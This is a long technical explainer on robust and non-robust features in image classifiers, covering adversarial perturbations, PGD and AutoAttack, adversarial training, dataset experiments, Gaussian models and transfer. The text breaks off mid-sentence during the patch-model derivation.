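# Robust and non-robust features as an explanation of what neural network classifiers learn and why small perturbations fool them

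## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and two meanings of "feature"

Robust and non-robust features are two kinds of pattern that an image classifier can use to tell one class from another. A robust feature still indicates the correct class after a small change to the image, while a non-robust feature can stop indicating that class or even start to indicate the wrong one. Researchers use the distinction to explain adversarial examples, which are images that a neural network gets wrong because of a change too small for people to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits their discovery to earlier work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and researchers have disputed the cause ever since. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

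### How a network learns to classify

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in most experiments in this field, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a point x with 3,072 coordinates, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Each also has one of ten labels, such as cat, ship or aeroplane.

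A neural network turns x into a label through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. For inputs of a given length, the sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, so you can picture a neuron's weights as an arrow in the direction the neuron responds to most strongly. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

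Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise a loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ideally, one would minimise the loss over every image the network might meet, but nobody has access to all of those, so in practice one minimises the average over a training set (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). Gradient descent does this by repeatedly calculating how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then changing all the weights slightly to reduce it.

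This is standard training. Its loss depends only on the unmodified training images, so two networks that fit those images equally well have the same loss, however differently they classify nearby images.

### How a tiny change becomes a large one

"Nearby" means within a chosen distance of the original image, called the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε that the network puts in a different class.

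Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two distances. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the standard budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in L-infinity for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps.

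Eight steps out of 255 sounds harmless. To see why it isn't, take a classifier with a single linear score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂,

where a positive score means cat and a negative one means dog. Let every weight be either +0.05 or −0.05, and suppose that some photograph of a cat scores +2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for cat. No coordinate does much of the work here. On average each one contributes 2/3,072, or about 0.00065.

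If we shift every coordinate by 8/255 (about 0.031), down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative, each shift lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.05, or about 0.0016. This assumes that no pixel is so dark or so bright that the shift takes it outside the allowed range. Together, the 3,072 shifts lower the score by 4.8, from +2 to −2.8, and the classifier now gives dog a probability of 94%.

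So the perturbation is tiny compared with the range of a pixel, but it is more than twice as large as the evidence that the average pixel carries, and only the second comparison matters for the classification. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, with n coordinates and weights of average size m, changing each coordinate by ε can move the score by ε × m × n. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of coordinates, even when ε stays fixed. They also tested this on a logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an L-infinity budget of 0.25, which is much larger than 8/255, though people can still read the digits.

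Random noise of the same size does not have this effect. Suppose each coordinate of the cat photograph still moves by 8/255, but a coin toss decides the direction. Most of the effects on the score cancel, so it typically moves by about 0.09 and the classifier still labels the photograph a cat. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that random noise also needs a very large variance to fool real networks.

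Robustness also depends on the choice of norm. The strongest attack within an L2 budget of 0.5 moves x directly against the weight vector, whose length is about 2.8. This lowers the score by 1.4, to +0.6, so the classifier still labels the photograph a cat. The L-infinity attack above, which changed the label, had an L2 length of about 1.7, well outside this budget. Calling a classifier robust therefore means very little without stating the budget.

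Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks are significantly less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The linear example is still a good guide to how many small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why a deep network, which could bend its boundaries away from the data, is so easy to fool.

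### Attacks, defences and how to score them

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image takes over the role of the weights in the linear example. For each coordinate it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction on every coordinate. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

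xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point inside.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Trying every perturbation is infeasible for a large network, so in practice one runs an attack and counts the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, which is too high if the attack is weak. Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail for trivial reasons. If a network is extremely confident, its cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. When they divided all the logits of one published defence by a constant, which doesn't change its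 decisions, PGD went from useless to effective.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network and needs no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 of them. They present it as a minimal test rather than a definitive one. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the public leaderboard RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

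The main defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained this way could end up giving every image the same label. Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

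The RobustBench leaderboard illustrates the gap between the two kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255 in L-infinity, a standardly trained network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The Mądry model scores 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and scores 93.68% and 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.59 percentage points for the leaderboard's robust CIFAR-10 models at this perturbation size, compared with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture.

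A perturbation made for one network often fools a separately trained one, so attackers don't always need access to their target. Researchers call this transfer. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones, especially against a robust target. With seven steps of PGD at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 50.0% accuracy under direct attack, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with standard training. Any explanation of adversarial examples still has to account for transfer, because separately trained networks would have no reason to share adversarial examples that came from accidents peculiar to each network.

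### Two senses of "feature"

Most of the explanations in this field talk about features, and they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

In the accounts that start from the data, a feature is a function. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it as any function that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. A classifier then computes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant, and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. The definition is broad enough that in the cat-and-dog example each pixel is a feature, and so is the whole score s(x).

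In accounts that start from the network's weights, a feature is a direction. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, construct artificial images out of patches and give each class two fixed vectors, one robust and one non-robust. Every patch contains some amount of one of the two vectors, plus noise. They measure what the network has learned by how far its neurons' weights point along each vector. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, use the centres of clusters of data points as their directions. The theory of "feature purification" by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which concerns how adversarial training cleans up a neuron's weights, also treats features as directions.

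*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) also uses "feature" to mean a direction, but in the space of a hidden layer's outputs rather than in the space of images.

Any direction in pixel space can be turned into a function: multiply the image by the vector, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. The reverse is often impossible, since no single direction in pixel space represents "furry". Some of the disagreements in the field depend on this difference. Suppose that a class has ten directions, each hard for an attacker to erase, and that a neuron's weights settle on the average of all ten, which is much easier to overturn. Someone who defines features as directions will conclude that the data contain only robust features, which training combined badly. But the neuron's output also predicts the label and breaks under a small perturbation,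 so it is a non-robust feature to someone who defines features as functions. The two could therefore disagree about whether the data contain non-robust features even if they agreed on every fact about the network.

### Why does standard training give the fragile network?

Robust networks exist as well as fragile ones. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that resists attack. For their patch images, Li and Li prove that a network whose weights point only along the robust vectors can bring the training loss close to zero, and so can one whose weights point only along the non-robust vectors. Under attack, the first makes almost no errors on new images and the second gets almost all of them wrong. Since both fit the training data, we still need to explain why standard training produces the fragile one.

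Some of the proposed explanations for why small perturbations fool classifiers can be true together. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to the data. They argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can flip, and that training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. Li and Li argue that gradient descent learns the non-robust vector first because it appears in many more patches of each image. Li and colleagues' explanation does not require non-robust directions. They argue that gradient descent makes each neuron average many robust directions, and that the average is easier to overturn than the individual directions. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful pattern, which points to defects in the classifier. The superposition hypothesis is that networks pack more features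 into a layer than it has dimensions, so an attacker can activate one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) raised this explanation tentatively, and Gorton and Lewis defend it as possibly the main cause.

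## The view that vulnerability comes from useful but fragile patterns in the data

The idea that predictive but fragile patterns in the data cause adversarial examples grew out of an artificial classification task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Four of that paper's five authors then worked with Andrew Ilyas on the 2019 paper that introduced the field's definitions of robust and non-robust features and tested the idea on photographs.

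### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the artificial task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 coordinates. The first coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so it is mostly noise and only weakly correlated with the label.

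Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time, and the sign of any one weak coordinate is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. If accuracy is the only goal, the average is a better predictor than x₁.

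An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.06, or 2η, barely affects x₁, which moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst. But the same attacker can shift the mean of every weak coordinate from 0.03y to −0.03y, which gives these coordinates exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The average is then wrong 99.87% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes this. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

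δ × p / (1 − p)

against an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The argument behind the bound is a piece of counting. In 5% of inputs, x₁ has the wrong sign. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so even if all its mistakes fall among those 5%, it gets at least four-fifths of them right, by following the weak coordinates against x₁. The attack then takes the 95% of inputs in which x₁ is right and reverses their weak coordinates. To the classifier, these look just like the inputs on which it learned to overrule x₁. It overrules x₁ again in at least four-fifths of them, this time wrongly, which leaves at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (The remaining 5% now look like ordinary inputs from the opposite class,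 and the classifier gets those wrong too.)

More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Changing the training objective does improve robustness. For slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, has more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training instead gives every weak coordinate a weight of zero, so the classifier's accuracy is p both on clean inputs and under attack.

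Real networks show a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues' network had a standard accuracy of 92.20% with ordinary training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% when trained against L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Across four categories of the RobustBench leaderboard, Bunzel found that robust models had lower standard accuracy than their standard counterparts, by an average of between 3.5 percentage points (CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget) and 17.5 (CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes). Only two robust models beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The drop in accuracy depends on having plenty of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few images of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised standard accuracy.

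This does not prove that the trade-off is inevitable for photographs. In the artificial task, it arises because the designers gave the only robust feature a 5% error rate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one.

### What makes a feature useful, and what makes it robust

To talk about real images in these terms, Ilyas and colleagues needed definitions that don't depend on knowing the distribution. They shift and scale each feature function f so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, f is useful if

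E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. In words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows to each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ well above zero but fails the second test for every γ, including γ = 0. Failing at γ = 0 means that the attacker can make the feature's average correlation with the label negative.

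Standard training can't tell a robust feature from a non-robust one. Take a classifier that gives each feature a weight w and adds a constant b, and take the simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label:

loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w · E[ y · f(x) ].

Each feature enters this formula only through its usefulness. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.6, and under attack one falls to 0.5 and the other to −0.8. Raising the weight of either by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.06, so gradient descent raises both weights equally. The same step lowers the adversarial loss by 0.05 for a classifier with only the first feature, but raises it by 0.08 for a classifier with only the second. Cross-entropy is more complicated, but in standard training it too depends only on the unmodified images.

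### The price of fragility in a linear feature

For linear features, one can calculate robust usefulness exactly. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers features of the form f(x) = a·x / ‖a‖_Σ, where a is a vector of weights and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. Dividing by it gives the feature a variance of 1. Since f is linear, a perturbation δ simply adds a·δ / ‖a‖_Σ to its value, and the attacker chooses the δ that pushes this as far as possible against the label. The result is

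robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here ‖a‖_* is the dual norm, the largest change in a·x that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Against an L-infinity attacker it is the sum of the absolute weights, and against an L2 attacker it is the ordinary length of a. So a feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the feature varies across images.

Applied to the artificial task, with an L-infinity budget of 0.06, the formula gives these values:

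| Feature | Usefulness | Loss from the attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong coordinate x₁ | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak coordinates | 0.95 | 1.90 | −0.95 |

For the average, the weights are 1/10,000 each and add up to 1. The standard deviation of the average over the whole dataset is 0.0316, which is larger than the 0.01 above because it includes the difference between the two classes. The loss is therefore 0.06 × 1 / 0.0316, or 1.90. The average is the most useful feature in the table and also the most harmful one under attack.

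As with classifiers, whether a feature counts as robust depends on the budget and the norm. The same average counts as robust with an L-infinity budget below 0.03. It also counts as robust with an L2 budget of 0.06, which lowers its usefulness by only 0.02. An L2 attacker would need a budget of more than 3 to reverse it.

Goh then looked for such features in real images, the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10, by examining the main directions in which those images vary. Directions that carried fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was both very useful and very fragile. But when Goh added up all the directions below a certain level of robustness, each with its sign chosen to match the label, the sum was a useful, non-robust feature with the same structure as the average in the artificial task.

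### Removing the fragile features from a dataset

If vulnerability comes from features in the data, standard training on data without those features should produce a robust network. This is easy to try with linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, and found that standard training on only the few pixels that correlated best with the label made it more robust than adversarial training on all the pixels.

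Nobody can delete features from a photograph this way, because the features that a deep network uses aren't single pixels. Ilyas and colleagues instead used a network as a filter, after adversarially training it on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. They treated the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores, as its features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to change its pixels so that the layer's outputs nearly matched those for x. They then gave the new image the label of x.

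Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, any pattern left over from it should be useless for predicting the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still be informative. This assumes that the optimisation does not change any other features, which the researchers could not check directly.

The collection of these images is the robustified dataset. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset by the same procedure, but with a standard network as the filter. They then ran standard training on both and tested the resulting networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, clean and under PGD attack:

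| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it classifies almost half of the test images correctly at a budget of 0.25. The control shows that rebuilding images does not by itself produce robustness. The results also held when the new network and the filter had different architectures, so the images can't simply have encoded the filter's weights.

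Still, the network is only partly robust. At a budget of 0.5, it keeps 21.85% accuracy, against 70.90% for the adversarially trained network. Some of the shortfall arises because the rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 77% on the images it was trained on, 62% on new images rebuilt the same way and 48% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues also tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second attack at this budget, and the 48% did not fall much. But AutoAttack, a stronger test, did not exist yet, so all of these robust accuracies are upper bounds.

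The experiment rules out the explanation that architecture and training method make a network fully vulnerable whatever data it is trained on. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that the partly robust network had the same architecture and training method as fragile ones.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The robustified dataset shows what happens without the fragile features, but it doesn't show that those features are any use on their own. For that, Ilyas and colleagues needed a dataset in which nothing else predicts the label. They built it as follows:

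1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbed image that the network puts in class t, within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the saved images, then test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

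To a person, the labels in this adversarial dataset look wrong, with cats labelled "deer" and ships labelled "truck". In one version, the researchers chose the target class t at random for each image. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog".

With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. With fixed targets, it classified 43.7% correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet animal photographs into nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4% at an L2 budget of 3. Networks trained on the original images reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on Restricted ImageNet.

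Engstrom and colleagues explain the logic by contrasting two possible worlds. In the first, perturbations work because networks have flaws that are irrelevant to real images. A new network trained on such perturbations would learn to respond to the same irrelevant pattern, which would not help it classify ordinary test images. In the second, perturbations work by changing patterns that distinguish real deer from real dogs. The new network should do well on the test only in the second world, and the actual network did. Critics have disputed this inference. Eric Wallace, for example, read the result as a form of distillation, in which the new network copies the old one.

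#### Why the lower score is the better evidence

Accuracy is lower with fixed targets, but they make the stronger test. Suppose a robust feature f equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. With random targets, half of the cats and half of the dogs get the label "cat", and the attack raises their f to 1.1 and −0.9 respectively. The average of f is then 0.1 over all images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over all images labelled "dog". The attack has created a weak but correct link between a robust feature and the label. A network could learn this link and do well on the test images, where f is a full 1 or −1, without using any fragile feature. This is called robust feature leakage.

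With fixed targets, every cat has the label "dog" and an f of 0.9, while every dog has the label "cat" and an f of −0.9. A network that learns from f gets every test image wrong. In general, a robust feature in the fixed-target dataset is associated with the wrong class, so learning from it can only lower the test score.

This also makes it possible to measure which kind of feature the new network relies on more. A network that relies on robust features should classify an ordinary photograph of a deer as "dog", because the images that looked like deer in its training set had that label. One that relies on fragile features should classify it as "deer". Ilyas and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network assigned 43.7% of the test images to their true class and 16.2% to the next class in the list.

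They then repeated the experiment with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which should leave most fragile features unchanged. The proportions reversed, to 5.8% for the true class and 65.5% for the next one. So the new network could learn robust features with the wrong labels, but it mostly didn't when the perturbations came from a standard network.

#### How far the claim goes

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five sets of medical images with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The new networks beat chance on all five. On tissue slides they reached 59.24%, against 11% for guessing, though leakage may account for part of this because the targets were random. Networks trained adversarially on the original slides scored 76.08%, against 88.55% for standard ones, which fits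 the idea that the fragile features carry real information. But on slides altered by blur, noise and other corruptions, the adversarially trained networks scored 45.78% and the standard ones 24.89%, so "useful" here means useful on images like those in the training set.

"Useful" also means useful on average, so a useful pattern can still mislead a network on some images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone was right on 10.00% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. The researchers argue that fragile patterns misled the standard network on the second group. When they removed the fine detail from those images, it classified 31.8% of them correctly. This is suggestive, but any two networks disagree on some images, and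 the standard network had got all of these wrong, so changing them could not have lowered its score.

Engstrom and colleagues also explicitly allow that flaws in networks can cause some adversarial examples, but they claim that useful features cause enough of them that fixing the flaws would not make networks robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples caused by flaws "adversarial bugs".

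### A robust feature with a fragile contaminant

Goh found a problem in the definition. The feature x₁ from the artificial task is useful and robust. If the inputs also have a second coordinate, z, that is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of only 0.02, we can scale z to a variance of 1, add it to x₁, and scale the sum to a variance of 1.

The sum has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from x₁. But an L-infinity budget of 0.06 is three times the standard deviation of z, so an attacker can move the scaled z a long way. By the formula above, the attack lowers the usefulness of the sum by 2.16, to −1.53. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, yet nothing in the data is both useful and fragile, because x₁ is robust and z is useless.

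Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows contaminated features, which combine a useful part with a useless one, but reply that their experiments rule them out. If the first network had relied on such features, an attack that pushed a cat towards "deer" would have flipped only the useless part, and the useful part would still have indicated "cat". The new network trained on the fixed-target dataset would then have learned to link the useful part with the wrong class and failed on the test images, but it scored 43.7% on them.

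Goh agrees that the fixed-target experiment separates the two cases, and says that finding a definition that does so is an open problem. Until there is one, a feature inside a network that meets the current formal definition is not enough to show that the data contain a pattern that is both predictive and fragile. One also has to show that a network can learn to classify from the fragile part alone.

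### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

The experiments do not show what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues answer this for a simple case in which each of two classes is a normally distributed cloud of points. The clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ, and are centred at μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. It divides by the variance, so it gives the most weight to directions with little spread.

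Suppose the data have two coordinates. The first has class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has class means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second separates the classes much better, because its means are three standard deviations from zero rather than one. The best classifier gives the first coordinate a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.3/0.01 = 30, and it is right 99.9% of the time.

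An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move an input by up to that distance in any direction. A shift of 0.5 is a quarter of a standard deviation along the first coordinate and five standard deviations along the second. The classifier measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), but the attacker's budget limits ordinary Euclidean distance. The attacker therefore makes almost the whole shift along the second coordinate, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 6%.

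The first theorem in Ilyas and colleagues makes this general. They let the attacker make a perturbation of any size but charge a penalty for its length, set by a constant C. For a classifier that has learned the true distribution, the attack then raises the loss by

Σᵢ ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − d,

where d is the number of dimensions and σᵢ is the variance along the i-th axis. With C = 200 and the variances above, 4 and 0.01, the increase is 3.0, nearly all of it from the second coordinate. If both variances were 2.005, which leaves their total unchanged, it would be 0.01. For any fixed total, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. The clouds are then perfectly round, and the two ways of measuring distance agree.

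Their second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this model, for budgets that aren't too large. It learns the same class means as standard training, but replaces the true covariance with

½Σ + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The classifier thus treats every direction as noisier than it is, and the change is proportionally greatest for the directions with the least noise. For a budget of 0.5 in our example, λ is about 3.6, and the variances go from 4 and 0.01 to about 4.5 and 0.34. The weights become 0.44 and 0.88. Accuracy on clean inputs falls from 99.9% to 90%, and accuracy under attack rises from 6% to 77%. The fragile coordinate keeps some influence but no longer decides the result.

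A third theorem shows that, for the least favourable choice of class centres, the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive is better aligned with the line between the two centres after adversarial training than after standard training. In the example, the angle between this direction and the line is about 80 degrees after standard training and 55 degrees after adversarial training. This may explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss gradients of adversarially trained image networks follow visible edges in the picture, while those of standard networks look like noise.

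Photographs don't form normal clouds, so results about such clouds can mislead. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier reaches perfect accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even when the perturbations leave almost all of the training data effectively mislabelled. This doesn't happen on CIFAR-10. The two-cloud model shows exactly how vulnerability could come from the data, but only the dataset experiments can provide evidence that it does in photographs.

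### Why a perturbation for one network fools another

If fragile features belong to the data, they also explain why perturbations transfer between classifiers. In the artificial task, every classifier trained for accuracy relies on the weak coordinates, regardless of its training sample. As Tsipras and colleagues noted, shifting all of these coordinates against the label therefore fools every such classifier.

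Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that, among real networks, architectures better at learning the fragile features a given network uses would also be fooled more often by its adversarial examples. To test this, they made a fixed-target dataset with a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, and trained five other architectures on it. The better an architecture then scored on ordinary test images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network of that architecture. The same held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong class. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which were built not to transfer, also fit the pattern, since a network trained on them learned nothing that helped with real images.

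Five architectures are a small sample, and recent measurements complicate the explanation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that separately trained standard classifiers shared almost no adversarial sensitivity, and that perturbations transferred well only among adversarially trained ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that perturbations made for adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made for standard networks, and suggests that the former change visible features that many networks rely on. Standard networks did share vulnerabilities when their architectures were closely related.

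These results are compatible with the idea that perturbations transfer because networks share features. They fit less well with the more specific claim that any two standard networks will learn much the same fragile features from the same data. Which fragile features a network learns seems to depend on its architecture as well as the data. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed that only certain architectures might be able to learn some of these features.

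## The view that standard training builds weights from the non-robust direction

Standard training does not penalise fragile patterns, but that alone doesn't explain why they should dominate the weights. Li and Li argue that they dominate because gradient descent learns them first, and by then the loss is too small to drive much learning of the robust patterns. They prove this for a two-layer network on artificial images in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

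Their approach belongs to feature learning theory, which tracks how strongly a network's weights point along chosen directions during training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how theorists have used patch-based data like theirs to study subjects from optimisers to data augmentation, and extends the approach to adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from a robust teacher network.

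### Images made of patches

An image in the model consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers, and has one of k labels. Each class has a robust direction u and a non-robust direction v. All of these directions have length 1, and each lies along its own coordinate axis, so no two of them overlap. Every patch contains one of the two directions of the image's class:

robust patch = α · u + noise

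non-robust patch = β · v + noise

The strengths α and β are positive. They can vary from patch to patch, but Li and Li assume they stay close to their averages, so we can treat them as constants.

Two conditions set the directions apart. Robust patches are stronger, with α much larger than β. Non-robust patches are more common, so much so that

(number of robust patches) × α³ ≪ (number of non-robust patches) × β³,

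where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The cubes match the network's activation function.

Li and Li compare the robust patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, which are easy to see but fill only a small part of a photograph. They compare the non-robust patches to the texture of the fur blended into a random background. The noise vector in these patches is about as long as β · v, so a person would see little there.

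The attacker has an L-infinity budget ε that is a little larger than β and much smaller than α. Since each direction occupies one coordinate, the attacker can change the amount of any direction in any patch by up to ε. The attacker can therefore erase β · v, but can only reduce α · u to (α − ε) · u.

Li and Li's simulation has two classes and 16 patches. One patch is robust, with α = 2, and fifteen are non-robust, with β = 1. The budget is 1.2. The two sides of the second condition are then 8 and 15. This gap is much smaller than the theory requires, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

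### How the patches end up in the weights

The network has m neurons for each class. As in other convolutional networks, each neuron applies the same weight vector w to every patch. The score for a class is the sum of φ(w · x) over all of its neurons and all patches x, where φ is a smoothed version of ReLU. With the simulation's settings,

φ(z) = 0 for z below 0, z³/3 for z between 0 and 1, and z − 2/3 for z above 1.

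A weak match between the weights and the patch therefore produces almost no output. The output is 0.0003 for z = 0.1 and 0.33 for z = 1.

Let π be the probability that the network gives to class i. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights of a neuron for class i by

η × average over training images of [ (1 − π or −π) × Σ φ′(w · x) x ],

where η is the learning rate, φ′ is the slope of φ, and the sum runs over the patches of the image. The factor is 1 − π for images of class i and −π for all others. So every step adds patches of class i to the weights and subtracts patches of other classes. After any number of steps, the weights are equal to

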